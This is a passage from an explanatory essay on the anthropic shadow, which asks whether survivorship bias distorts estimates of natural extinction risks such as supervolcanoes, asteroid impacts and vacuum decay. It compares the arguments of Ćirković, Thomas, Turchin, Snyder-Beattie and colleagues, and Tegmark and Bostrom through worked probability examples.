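How well these analogies apply depends on how the sample was selected. Thomas imagines a researcher, David, who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence about the diet, because David only looked for people who had lived to 100. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Thomas similarly changes the fishing story so that the net was designed to catch every fish in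 the pond. Its large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish. In both original stories, the sample is fixed in a way that doesn't depend on whether the diet works or whether the pond has small fish. The dispute is over whether anything fixed the Earth's survival in that way.

### Which hazards fall in the shadow

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect a hazard that meets three conditions: it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its frequency is uncertain, and that frequency is estimated mostly from evidence on Earth. They list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, very strong solar flares, supernovae (exploding stars), and gamma-ray bursts (brief flashes of radiation from the most energetic explosions astronomers have detected). Human-made dangers mostly fall outside the argument because they have no long geological record that we could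 misread.

Supervolcanoes are perhaps the clearest case. They leave their traces on the Earth itself, in collapsed craters, ash and ice cores, and they can be deadly enough for the argument to matter. Vast volcanic activity may have caused the extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 251 million years ago, which killed the great majority of the Earth's species.

Within each hazard, the anthropic shadow hides the larger and more recent events. Larger events are more likely to leave no survivors, and recent ones leave too little time for recovery, which seems to take tens of millions of years after a mass extinction. The object that struck Chicxulub in Mexico about 65 million years ago, at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, was 10 to 20 kilometres across. Ćirković (2008) points out in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* that this impact doesn't prevent us from being here now, but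 a 20-kilometre asteroid striking within the last million years would have. Erosion, by contrast, removes older traces first. Ćirković and colleagues treat it as a separate bias and say that analysts should correct for both.

They see a possible sign of the shadow in a plot of the Earth's known craters by age and size, which shows almost no large, recent craters. This is weak evidence, because large impacts are rare anyway. If an impact of a certain size happens once in 100 million years on average, the chance of none in the last 10 million years is about 90%, even if such an impact would have harmed nobody.

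Selection can also make a record overstate the danger. Ćirković suggests that humans evolved only because the Chicxulub impact was about the right size, and that a smaller or larger one would have prevented our existence. Observers who needed extinctions to clear the way for them will always find enough extinctions in their past, even if most planets have fewer. The Earth's history might therefore overstate the usual rate of such catastrophes. The eruption model excludes this effect because in it a quiet history always produces observers.

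### Evidence from elsewhere

Relying on the Earth's own past can understate a danger, so the remedy is evidence that doesn't depend on it. Astronomers already have plenty of such evidence for some dangers. They know enough about the stars near the Sun to show that a collision with a star or black hole is very unlikely, so Ćirković and colleagues think the anthropic shadow hardly affects that estimate. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are harder to assess, but astronomers can count them in galaxies like our own. Ćirković also mentions the nearby star Tau Ceti, which seems to have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun, although it may be twice as old. Any Earth-like planet there would probably suffer much heavier bombardment than ours.

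Direct searches for asteroids that cross the Earth's path now matter more than craters for estimating the risk of impacts. Craters still matter because there is a faint possibility that telescopes have missed a population of large, dark objects. The Moon looks like an ideal check on the Earth's crater record, because the same objects strike both bodies, erosion on the Moon is far weaker, and a large impact there needn't kill anyone on Earth. If the Earth has been lucky, the Moon should have more large, recent craters than the Earth's record suggests.

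In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought this check was possible in theory but not yet in practice. Scientists couldn't date enough lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones came from an exceptional period of bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Comparing the sizes of craters on other bodies would not require dates, but it would give only an average over billions of years.

Dating has since improved. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019) dated lunar craters more than 10 kilometres wide and less than a billion years old in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*. They found that the impact rate rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago, and that the Earth's craters show a similar pattern. *The moon's craters suggest Earth hasn't erased lots of past impacts*, by Grossman, reports that Hergarten and Kenkmann think there are too few craters to support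 much of a conclusion. Even if the match between the Earth's and the Moon's craters holds up, it mainly tests whether erosion has erased craters on Earth. An impact that leaves a 10-kilometre crater is much too small to remove all observers, so an anthropic shadow would appear only among the very largest craters, which are the fewest.

### From the true rate to the record

Ćirković and colleagues say of the Toba example that the actual probability of an eruption is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas finds it hard to tell what this estimate is meant to be. The sentence makes more sense if the estimate comes from an analyst who doesn't know the true rate and predicts future eruptions from their frequency in the record. Someone who already knows the rate is right to assign 1/11 to a past eruption and 1/2 to a future one, so the estimate can't be theirs.

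The formula, however, uses a known rate to give the frequency that survivors should expect to find, whereas that analyst has to infer an unknown rate from the frequency in the record. If the true chance of an eruption is 1/2 per period and only one eruption in ten is survivable, survivors with long records will typically find about one eruption in every eleven periods. Multiplying that frequency by 5.5 would be right only if the true rate were 1/2, and Thomas objects that doing so neglects how unlikely anyone was to survive so many periods at such a high rate.

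## Should a survivor correct the observed frequency upwards?

Thomas thinks a survivor should not correct the observed frequency. In his view, if a long record shows an eruption in one period out of eleven, the survivor should conclude that the chance of an eruption is about 1/11 per period, however deadly eruptions are. He argues for this with an extended version of the eruption model, in which one Earthling lives in each generation until life dies out. *P* is now the chance of an eruption before each generation, and *Q* is the chance that life survives an eruption. Jack is the *n*th Earthling, where *n* is large. He knows *Q* but not *P*, and he finds that eruptions preceded a fraction *f* of the generations so far.

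Thomas claims that Jack is in the same position as someone who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Thomas turns the coin example into the volcano example in three steps, changing one thing at a time.

### From a coin to a volcano

Suppose Jacob tosses a coin *n* times to estimate *P*, its chance of landing heads. If he gets *k* heads, the probability of his sequence of results is *P*^*k* × (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*). This is highest when *P* equals the observed frequency, *k*/*n*, and the peak narrows as the number of tosses grows. Unless Jacob ruled out the true value of *P* from the start, enough tosses will convince him that *P* is close to the observed frequency.

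Jacob now has a dog, Gemma, who barks with a known probability of 1 − *Q* each time she sees heads. This time she never barks. To someone in the next room, her silence would suggest few heads and so a coin that favours tails. But Jacob has counted the heads. Given *k* heads, the probability of silence is *Q*^*k* whatever the coin's bias, so the silence adds nothing to what he knows about *P*. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had made the same point with a planet on which each catastrophe may turn the sky from blue to green. Inhabitants who can count their past catastrophes learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour.

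In the next case, eruptions replace heads and fatal eruptions replace barks. Jill is the *n*th Martian, and nothing threatens life on Mars. She studies the Earth and finds eruptions with frequency *f*, none of them fatal. The arithmetic is the same as Jacob's, but a fatal eruption affects how many people will ever exist, and Gemma's barking presumably doesn't. A critic could most easily challenge Thomas's claim that this difference doesn't affect how Jill should reason about chances.

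The last step is from Jill to Jack. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, but Jack could not. If the anthropic shadow distorts Jack's evidence, he and Jill should reach different conclusions. Yet they can share almost everything they know, including the rules governing eruptions, the whole history of both planets, and the fact that Jack is the *n*th Earthling and Jill the *n*th Martian. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". Jack's only extra evidence is "I am Jack", which could affect his estimate only if it were more probable for some values of *P* than for others. But whatever *P* is, the shared evidence leaves exactly two people he could be, and Thomas sees no reason to favour either.

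One might object that Jack, unlike Jill, could have known without looking that no eruption was fatal, since he wouldn't exist otherwise. Thomas replies that reason alone couldn't tell Jack that he wasn't Jill. He had to learn that he lives on Earth and that life there depends on surviving eruptions.

A better objection is that Jack, unlike the prisoner facing the firing squad, never waited to see whether he would survive. But Jill did not wait either. Most of the eruptions happened before she was born, and nobody would tell her to ignore them for that reason.

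### Two effects that cancel

Suppose that *Q* is 0.1 and that Jack's record shows two eruptions in 22 periods, a frequency of 1/11. He compares the hypothesis that *P* is also 1/11 with the hypothesis that *P* is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high. If *P* is 1/2, survivors should expect to find a frequency of 1/11.

| | If *P* = 1/11 | If *P* = 1/2 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 22 periods | 15% | 1 in 515,000 | 78,800 to 1 for 1/11 |
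| Two eruptions, given survival | 1.9% | 28% | 15.3 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.28% | 1 in 1.8 million | 5,150 to 1 for 1/11 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. If *P* were 1/11, about 80% of surviving planets would have no eruptions in their record, so finding two is surprising and points towards a higher rate. But the first row matters much more, because at a rate of 1/2 almost no planet would have lasted long enough for anyone to count its eruptions.

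The two effects combine so neatly because the probability of exactly two eruptions in 22 periods, both survivable, is

231 × *P*² × (1 − *P*)^20 × *Q*²

where 231 is the number of ways to place two eruptions among 22 periods. The factor *Q*² is the same on both hypotheses, so it drops out when Jack compares them. If eruptions were harmless, survival would favour neither hypothesis, and the count alone would favour 1/11 by 5,150 to 1. If only one eruption in a hundred were survivable, survival would favour 1/11 by about 423,000 to 1 and the count would favour 1/2 by about 82 to 1, which again gives 5,150 to 1.

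Thomas argues that the proposed correction is a form of base-rate neglect, which means focusing on new evidence and forgetting how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a test misses 1% of those who have it and always clears those who don't. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but about ten sick patients will test negative along with the one healthy patient, so someone who tests negative is still probably sick. Similarly, the count of eruptions is evidence for a high rate, but the observer's survival has already made a high rate extremely improbable.

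Correcting the observed frequency upwards would mislead many more survivors than it helped, although a defender of the correction can fairly reply that survivors on dangerous planets will underestimate the risk without it. Among a billion planets with *P* = 1/2, about 550 will have survivors with two eruptions in their record. Among a billion quieter planets with *P* = 1/11, about 2.8 million will. Multiplying the frequency by 5.5 would give the right rate on the 550 planets and the wrong one on the 2.8 million.

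As with the lethal devices, the answer depends on the original mix. If dangerous planets had outnumbered quieter ones by a million to one, survivors with this record would still be almost 200 times as likely to live on a dangerous planet as on a quieter one. Death plays no part in this, since Jacob should be just as reluctant to conclude that a coin is biased if it came from a bag in which fair coins outnumber biased ones by a million to one.

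In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Will Howard tried to show that trusting the record leads to bad decisions. In his game, a player draws balls from a jar, putting each one back, and dies on drawing a red one. After an unknown number of rounds, a surviving player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. No survivor has seen a red ball, so after enough rounds, survivors who trust their record will always draw again, even if a fifth of the balls are red. Howard first concluded that survivors should keep their initial estimate, but he changed his mind after simulating the game.

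For example, suppose 1,000 people play, half with jars containing 5% red balls and half with jars containing 40%. After ten draws, about 299 of the first group and three of the second are still alive. If all the survivors draw again, about 16 will die, compared with about 30 if they all take the fixed risk. Drawing again is the worse choice for the three with the dangerous jars, but if every survivor followed a rule that protected those three, more of the others would die.

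The same analysis applies to events that nobody survives. Ćirković and colleagues do not trust the record of such events, but Thomas replies that a long empty record is good evidence that *P* is close to 0. An estimate of exactly 0 would probably be too low, but the same would be true of Jacob's estimate if his coin had landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

### Matching belief to chance

Thomas's argument depends on the premise that if Jacob knows a coin has a chance *p* of landing heads, and he has no special information about the toss, he should believe to degree *p* that it will land heads. This premise can give different answers depending on whether Jacob already knows who he is, even though it seems too obvious to dispute.

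Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world will have 10 people (tails) or 100 (heads), and Jacob is one of them either way. He then loses his memory so thoroughly that he knows he is one of these people but not which one. If he assigns a probability of 1/2 to heads and then learns "I am Jacob", he has to conclude that tails is 10 times as likely as heads, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one. His probability for heads can therefore match the coin's chance of 1/2 before he learns who he is or afterwards, but not both.

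Thomas thinks Jacob should follow the known chances once he learns who he is. The advice to follow known chances was meant for people in normal situations, who know who they are, and Thomas leaves open what someone who doesn't should think. If Jacob instead followed the chances before learning who he is, he would afterwards have to be oddly confident about the coin. Even if he has not yet tossed it, and the other 90 people will be born only if it lands heads, he would have to be 91% confident that a fair coin will land tails. This is a version of the doomsday argument, according to which humanity is likely to end sooner than the known risks suggest, because a small total population would make it less surprising to be one of the people alive so far.

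Thomas's choice also has a drawback. For Jacob to end up with a credence of 1/2 in heads, he must have favoured heads by 10 to 1 before he knew who he was. The self-indication assumption (SIA) implies the same odds, and many philosophers reject SIA because of the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In the online discussion, Scott Alexander asked whether the paper applies SIA without using the term, and a commenter called trammell replied that it doesn't rely on SIA. Thomas's premise is certainly narrower than SIA, since it concerns known chances and doesn't by itself commit a physicist to preferring whichever theory implies more observers.

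More importantly, rejecting the premise does not bring back the anthropic shadow. A reasoner who matches chances before learning who she is will expect more danger than Thomas allows. But as Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the same discussion, Jill on Mars would also have to expect more danger if she and Jack count the same people as fellow observers. Jill could have observed a fatal eruption, so Jack's inability to observe one cannot explain why they both expect more danger.

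### What SSA and SIA imply

The commenter trammell checked the two main rules for self-locating belief in a small example. The yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and the world lasts two years at most, with one person alive each year. Someone alive in the second year knows that the world survived the first. An ordinary Bayesian compares survival probabilities of 1/2 and 9/10 and lowers the probability of the high risk from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%. SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) give the same answer, because every history that is still possible contains the same number of people. If the world might last a third year, SIA still gives about 36%, but SSA gives about 40%. SSA gives the higher figure because under it, being in the second year when one might have been in the third is evidence for a short history.

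Adding planets also separates the rules. Finnveden worked out the case of two planets that share the same unknown risk, and it is easy to extend the calculation:

| Number of planets | SIA | SSA, counting everyone | SSA, counting only people alive in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Two | 36% | 39% | 43% |
| Very many | 36% | 41% | 50% |

The entries give the probability that a survivor in the second year should assign to the high risk. With many planets and everyone in the reference class, a follower of SSA should assign 41%. The doomsday argument makes this higher than the others' probability, though the difference looks like a modest anthropic shadow. She would already have assigned 56% in the first year, before any danger had passed, and survival multiplies her odds by 5/9, exactly as it does for an ordinary Bayesian. If the planets have different risks, with high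 and low ones mixed together, even this difference disappears.

Only the bottom right entry gives a full anthropic shadow, in which survivors learn nothing from having survived. It requires a great many inhabited planets and a reference class restricted to observers at the same stage of history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that there may be many such planets but questions what "the same stage" means once the class includes aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after someone first used language. The class could also include only people born since the invention of nuclear weapons, or only people who think about observation selection effects. The writer Alexey Turchin prefers a class of the last kind, and says such observers have existed for only about 50 years.

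It is hard to see why the danger of supervolcanoes should depend on the choice of reference class. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom himself treats insensitivity to the reference class as a mark of scientifically respectable reasoning and faults the doomsday argument for lacking it. An anthropic shadow that appears only with a very narrow reference class has the same fault. Finnveden found no mention of reference classes in the paper by Ćirković and colleagues, so they are unlikely to have meant their argument to depend on such a narrow one.

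A survivor who reasons like the non-learner also gets the full shadow, without using a reference class. Jonas Moss reasoned this way when he objected to *Against Anthropic Shadow* in its comments. The post's author replied with the roulette example, in which one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player who picks a gun at random, survives a shot and learns nothing from it should be indifferent between keeping that gun and switching. But players who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both shots, while players who keep the same gun have about a 1 in 2 chance. Moss withdrew his objection after noticing that he had taken survival for granted when estimating the danger but treated death as possible when deciding what to do.

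### Dangers that build up

Thomas's model assumes that the chance of an eruption is the same in every period, but the chance of many disasters changes over time. Pressure builds up in a magma chamber and strain along a fault, so a long quiet spell may mean that a disaster is due.

Suppose a planet is equally likely to be stable or unstable. If it is stable, it will never have a catastrophe. If it is unstable, stress is slowly building and will cause a catastrophe in one of the next 100 periods, each equally likely. The risk in the first period is 0.5%. After 90 quiet periods, the probability that the planet is unstable has fallen to 1/11, but an unstable planet that has lasted this long has a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe in the next period. The risk in that period is therefore 1/110, or about 0.9%, which is almost twice the risk in the first period even though the planet is now much more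 likely to be stable.

An analyst who assumed a constant rate would miss this and underestimate the risk. But Jill or a balloon engineer would make the same mistake using the same model, because the error comes from assuming a constant rate. That assumption can also make a danger look too large. A commenter on *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* points out that each asteroid that hits a planet leaves one fewer to hit it later. Extinction-scale impacts last peaked about 3.9 billion years ago, so an average over the Earth's whole history would overstate the present risk.

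Turchin, writing with two anonymous co-authors in 2022, gives the build-up of danger a larger role. He argues that survivors should expect to live in "anthropic fragility", in which a catastrophe is long overdue and a small human action could set it off. His main worry is climate change. Some climate models contain a second fairly stable state, a moist greenhouse tens of degrees hotter than today, and the Earth might tip into it. The planet has been about 15°C warmer without tipping, so a naive reader of the record would place the tipping point between 15°C and 45°C above the present temperature. Turchin divides these figures by ten and gets 1.5°C to 4.5°C, a warming that humans might cause this century.

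Turchin illustrates the calculation behind the factor of ten with a used car. Suppose a car has run 300,000 miles and only one car in 1,000 lasts that long. The original stock of cars has then halved about ten times, so half of the remaining cars will fail in the next 30,000 miles, a tenth of the distance already covered. If only one in a million lasted that long, the figure would be 15,000 miles. Even large differences in past luck have little effect on the answer, and Turchin uses a tenth of the past survival time as a rule of thumb.

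The calculation is correct if the buyer knows that the car was a one-in-a-thousand survivor. A buyer who doesn't know this should consider that the make may be durable. If half of all cars of a durable make reach 300,000 miles, the car's survival favours that make by 500 to 1. A commenter on Turchin's article showed how much the climate estimate also depends on the assumed chance of survival. The commenter considered a period 250 million years ago when the Earth was about 18°C warmer, and found that the expected further warming needed to cause a catastrophe is about 2.6°C if the planet had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping one, and 26°C if the chance was 1 in 2. After another exchange, about a simulated planet that began 6°C warmer than the Earth, Turchin arrived at a tipping point of roughly 10°C.

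Turchin has a better reply to critics who appeal to SIA. He says that survival favours safe planets, but dangerous ones may be so numerous that most survivors still live on them. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and another ten are certain to survive, about 100 of the first group and all ten of the second will have observers, so a survivor is probably on a dangerous planet that got lucky. An ordinary Bayesian would agree, because survival only lowers the odds of danger from 1,000:1 to 10:1. Turchin cites Toby Tyrrell's computer simulations of Earth-like planets, in which chance played a large part in whether they stayed habitable. This is a legitimate reason to worry, and Jill would find it equally persuasive.

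Death does bias estimates of how common safe planets are. About 9% of the surviving planets are safe, compared with 0.1% of all the planets at the start. Survivors who assumed that all planets were like the surviving ones would think safe planets almost a hundred times more common than they are. The Earth's record may therefore be a fair guide to the Earth but a poor one to the rest of the galaxy.

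Turchin is wrong to dismiss past warm periods altogether. About 55 million years ago, the Earth warmed by at least 8°C and then recovered. He suggests that this episode might have had a 99% chance of running out of control, and that we could only have observed the lucky outcome. But if a rival hypothesis put that chance at 1%, the recovery favours the rival by 99 to 1. His other reasons for caution don't depend on selection, so they would apply even if a runaway greenhouse killed nobody. The Sun is brighter now, humans are adding carbon dioxide faster, and there may be far more methane frozen in the seabed, so the old episode could be a poor guide to the next one.

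He also suggests that danger may produce observers, because intelligence is most useful to animals in an unstable environment. If so, our existence is evidence of an unstable past. But if instability encourages intelligence through events that leave traces, then, as with Gemma's silence, a survivor who has already counted those events learns nothing more about their rate from the fact that intelligence evolved.

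### From small disasters to fatal ones

Analysts often estimate the risk of fatal disasters from smaller ones. They count the eruptions of each size, fit a curve, and extend it to sizes that nobody has recorded. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* argues that survivors will underestimate severe crises most, and supports this with a simulation of 100,000 worlds that suffer disasters ranging from minor to fatal. A simulation in which every world faces the same odds can show that survivors find too few severe disasters, but not what survivors should infer when they don't know the odds. Thomas's calculation extends easily to many sizes of disaster. Each size has its own chance of occurring and its own chance of leaving survivors, and each survival factor drops out of the calculation separately.

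The absence of fatal disasters is therefore evidence about the far end of the curve, though it may be weak. Suppose that either 1 eruption in 20 is fatal or only 1 in 1,000. A record of 100 eruptions without a fatal one favours the lower figure by about 150 to 1, but a record of ten favours it by less than 2 to 1. With the shorter record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve that the analyst chose. In the discussion of *Caught in the glare of two anthropic shadows*, one participant asks whether there is any reason to use the same probability for large and small disasters. Volcanologists would have to answer that question, and a wrong answer would mislead Jill and Jack equally.

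Treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen is a related mistake. If the risk of flooding doesn't change, there is an even chance that the highest flood of the next century will exceed the highest of the last one. This is true even of a river that has never killed anyone, so the mistake doesn't depend on survivorship.

The survival factors drop out only if the deadliness of disasters is independent of how often they happen. Suppose that frequent eruptions tend to be mild, so that *Q* is 0.9 if *P* is 1/2 but only 0.1 if *P* is 1/11. Two survived eruptions are then 81 times as probable on the higher rate as they would be if *Q* were 0.1 on both hypotheses. Jack's odds for the lower rate fall from 5,150 to 1 to about 64 to 1, so he should raise his estimate a little. If frequent eruptions tend to be deadlier, he should lower it. Jill should make the same adjustments, because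 they depend on the eruptions having been survivable, not on who counts them.

Turchin lists "absence of the fat tail" among the signs of an anthropic shadow, meaning that the record contains small disasters but none above a certain size. But as with the missing large craters, survivors would find the same record if large disasters were simply rare. Near misses are a better test. If many nuclear crises had come close to destroying everyone, survivors should find fewer of them in the years when stockpiles were largest, because worlds with crises in those years would seldom have survived. Turchin reports that Anders Sandberg looked for such a dip, did not find one, and took this as evidence against a shadow. Turchin is not sure that it is.

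## What does survival so far say about natural extinction risk?

The most direct evidence of how often natural causes would wipe out a species like ours is how long we have survived, because our species has no past extinctions to count. The two best-known attempts to estimate a limit on natural risk from a length of time both try to allow for the fact that only survivors can do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall start from the age of our species, and Tegmark and Bostrom start from the date when the Earth formed.

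### The age of the species

Suppose that natural causes of every kind, including ones we have never thought of, give humanity the same small chance *μ* of dying out each year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − *μ*, and the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *μ*)^*t*. When *μ* is small this is almost exactly

exp(−*μt*)

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. This is how probable our survival was if the yearly risk is *μ*, so it is the likelihood that a Bayesian needs.

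Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take *t* to be 200,000 years, the approximate age of some fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100 million, humanity would almost certainly have lasted that long. At 1 in 87,000 it had a 10% chance, and at 1 in 14,000 a chance of one in a million. They conclude that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Starting the clock earlier gives stricter limits:

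| Starting point | Years survived | Risk at which survival had a 1 in 10 chance | Risk at which it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (Moroccan fossils) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

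A person's final estimate should also depend on their prior. Someone who began by treating all yearly risks as equally likely should now be 90% sure that the true yearly risk is below 1 in 87,000. If the risk has varied, the same calculation puts an upper bound on its average over the period.

The last row of the table counts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, which has included several species. Only ours is left, so the row follows the one line that happened to last, much as Thomas's researcher studied a diet by seeking out people who had already reached 100. The extinct species should count too. Fossils suggest that the median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk was constant, those spans correspond to annual extinction risks of about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million,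 so the limit of 1 in 870,000 still looks reasonable. Our own ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, in which case the natural risk was lower still.

Other mammals are a useful check because humans could be here to study them whether or not they had died out. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a typical species. That rate is well below the upper limits from the Ethiopian fossils but slightly above the strictest limit from the genus Homo.

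According to one estimate, volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occur every 17,000 years, far more often than once in 87,000 years. Most of them must therefore be survivable, unless our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky. If humanity had only just escaped extinction in the Toba eruption, other animals should have suffered badly too, but most species of great ape show no population collapse at that time, and human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, also report that newer evidence makes a near-extinction at Toba unlikely.

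### Waiting for observers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were concerned that a long past might be a precondition for studying it, since humans could not date fossils until they had language, writing and science. They therefore recalculated the likelihood of each level of risk, taking it as given that humanity developed these abilities before it died out. They tried four models of the time this takes:

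- a single lucky step that is equally likely in every year, as when a chance mutation makes language possible
- a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population is growing
- several steps that must happen in order
- a fixed waiting time with no luck involved

In the fixed-time model, the years before the threshold count for nothing. If observers always take *τ* years to appear, the likelihood becomes exp(−*μ*(*t* − *τ*)), so a species that is 200,000 years old and needed 190,000 of them to produce observers has a useful record of only 10,000 years. The lucky step has much less effect:

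| Time that observers need | Limit at 1 in 10 | Limit at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| One lucky step, however rare | 1 in 51,000 at most | 1 in 12,000 at most |
| Exactly 100,000 years | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| Exactly 190,000 years | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| Exactly 200,000 years | none | none |

Even an extremely rare step hardly moves the limits. Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but species like ours typically die out within 1,000. Very few species will ever produce observers, and those that do will have taken the step early, after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any species lives long enough to take it late. Their observers will find that their species has a very short past. A past of 200,000 years would be very unlikely if the risk were that high, so it remains strong evidence against such a risk.

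This argument is weaker if observers appear only after several steps, because early success becomes less likely. For an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year to be comfortably consistent with a 200,000-year survival record, observers would need about 16 rare steps in a row. Their chance of appearing within 10,000 years would then be less than one in a trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unrealistic to be that certain that observers would not appear so early.

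They reject the fixed-time model for a similar reason. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would be exp(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept that language, writing and science might have developed unusually fast through equal luck. Some evidence suggests they could have, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

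Thomas thinks the estimate never needed this defence. The corrected likelihoods take it for granted that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers, and so they leave out how improbable that was if the risk is high. They also leave out part of what we know, which is that observers appeared within the first *t* years and that humanity was still alive at the end of them. The probability of all this is

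exp(−*μt*) × *F*(*t*)

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that observers appear within *t* years if the species lives that long. *F*(*t*) may be large or tiny, but it is the same for every value of *μ*. It therefore drops out when one compares different risks, just as the chance of surviving an eruption did for Jack, and what remains is the likelihood that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues started with.

This holds even in the fixed-time model. Suppose there are two million species like ours, all of which need exactly 200,000 years to produce observers. Half face a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million, and half face a risk of 1 in 14,000. About 998,000 of the safer species will produce observers, and about one of the others will. An observer could therefore be almost certain that she belongs to a safer species before she learns its age. Learning that it is 200,000 years old would tell her nothing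 more, since every observer would find the same age.

The cancellation requires that the time observers take to appear is independent of extinction risk. Danger might plausibly speed up the evolution of intelligence, but the effect would have to be enormous to matter much. For a risk of 1 in 14,000 to remain credible, observers would need to be about a million times more likely to have appeared by now on a dangerous Earth than on a safe one.

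### Planets that formed late

Tegmark and Bostrom were responding to fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might destroy the Earth or trigger vacuum decay. They wanted to know how often natural events permanently sterilise a planet. They argued that the Earth's age doesn't rule out a high rate, because the average cosmic neighbourhood might be sterilised every 10,000 years and the Earth might have been lucky.

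Some scientists still take this view. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which estimates how common civilisations are, holds that the survival of life on Earth allows no meaningful conclusion about how probable it was. The paper then reasonably draws a conclusion from survival anyway. It calls life resilient because life has come through several global catastrophes, and it assumes only a 10% chance that life dies out at any given stage.

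Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead at when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They argued that if sterilising events were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They estimated when habitable planets form using a model from *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life* by Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004). The model combines the rate of star formation in the Milky Way with the supply of heavy elements, the danger from supernovae and the time that complex life needs to evolve. In this model, 75% of the stars that might have complex life are older than the Sun.

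If sterilising events happen once in *τ* years on average, Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the number of planets formed at time *t*ₚ after the Big Bang by

exp(−*t*ₚ/*τ*)

With *τ* at one billion years, a planet that formed at the same time as the Earth gets about 4.5% of the weight of one that formed 6 billion years after the Big Bang. The time observers take to evolve after their planet forms reduces every planet's weight by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the result.

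If *τ* were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours or later. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore rule out shorter values at 95% confidence. The limit falls to 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%, which they summarise as at most one sterilising event per billion years. They thought uncertainties in the planet model could change the answer by about 20%. That may be optimistic, since *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) found that most suitable stars are older than the Sun by an average of 3.13 billion years, compared with the figure of about 1 billion that Lineweaver and colleagues had found.

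The physicist Adrian Kent raised a more basic objection in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. Suppose one planet formed 6 billion years after the Big Bang and another formed at 9.1 billion, and each needs 4.6 billion years to produce observers. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate of one per billion years, each planet has about a 1% chance of lasting that long. A higher rate would make observers rarer on both planets by the same factor, so the proportion who live on the later one wouldn't change. We could then infer nothing about the rate from the Earth's formation date.

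Tegmark and Bostrom's factor is correct only if catastrophes can also act before a planet forms, as far back as the Big Bang. Kent points out that most of their examples can't. An asteroid can't hit a planet before it forms, and a black hole that drifted through the region long before the solar system formed would probably have left before it could swallow the Earth.

Kent posted his criticism in December 2005 as *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* and withdrew it two days later, promising a revised version. His objection is weakest for vacuum decay, because no planet could form later in a region that a bubble of the new vacuum had swept through. For black holes and strangelets (hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into a form called strange matter), Tegmark and Bostrom also point out that no other planet in the solar system has been destroyed in this way.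 That evidence avoids the selection problem, since we could have existed even if Mars had been destroyed.

Thomas argues that the formation date is unnecessary even for vacuum decay. We know that our part of the universe has gone 13.7 billion years without it, which has a likelihood of exp(−13.7/*τ*) if we measure *τ* in billions of years. The full evidence also includes the Earth's formation date and the time that observers took to evolve. But on Tegmark and Bostrom's own assumptions, the probabilities of those two facts don't depend on *τ*, so they cancel as *F*(*t*) did. At the same 95% standard, the plain estimate gives a minimum of about 4.5 billion years:

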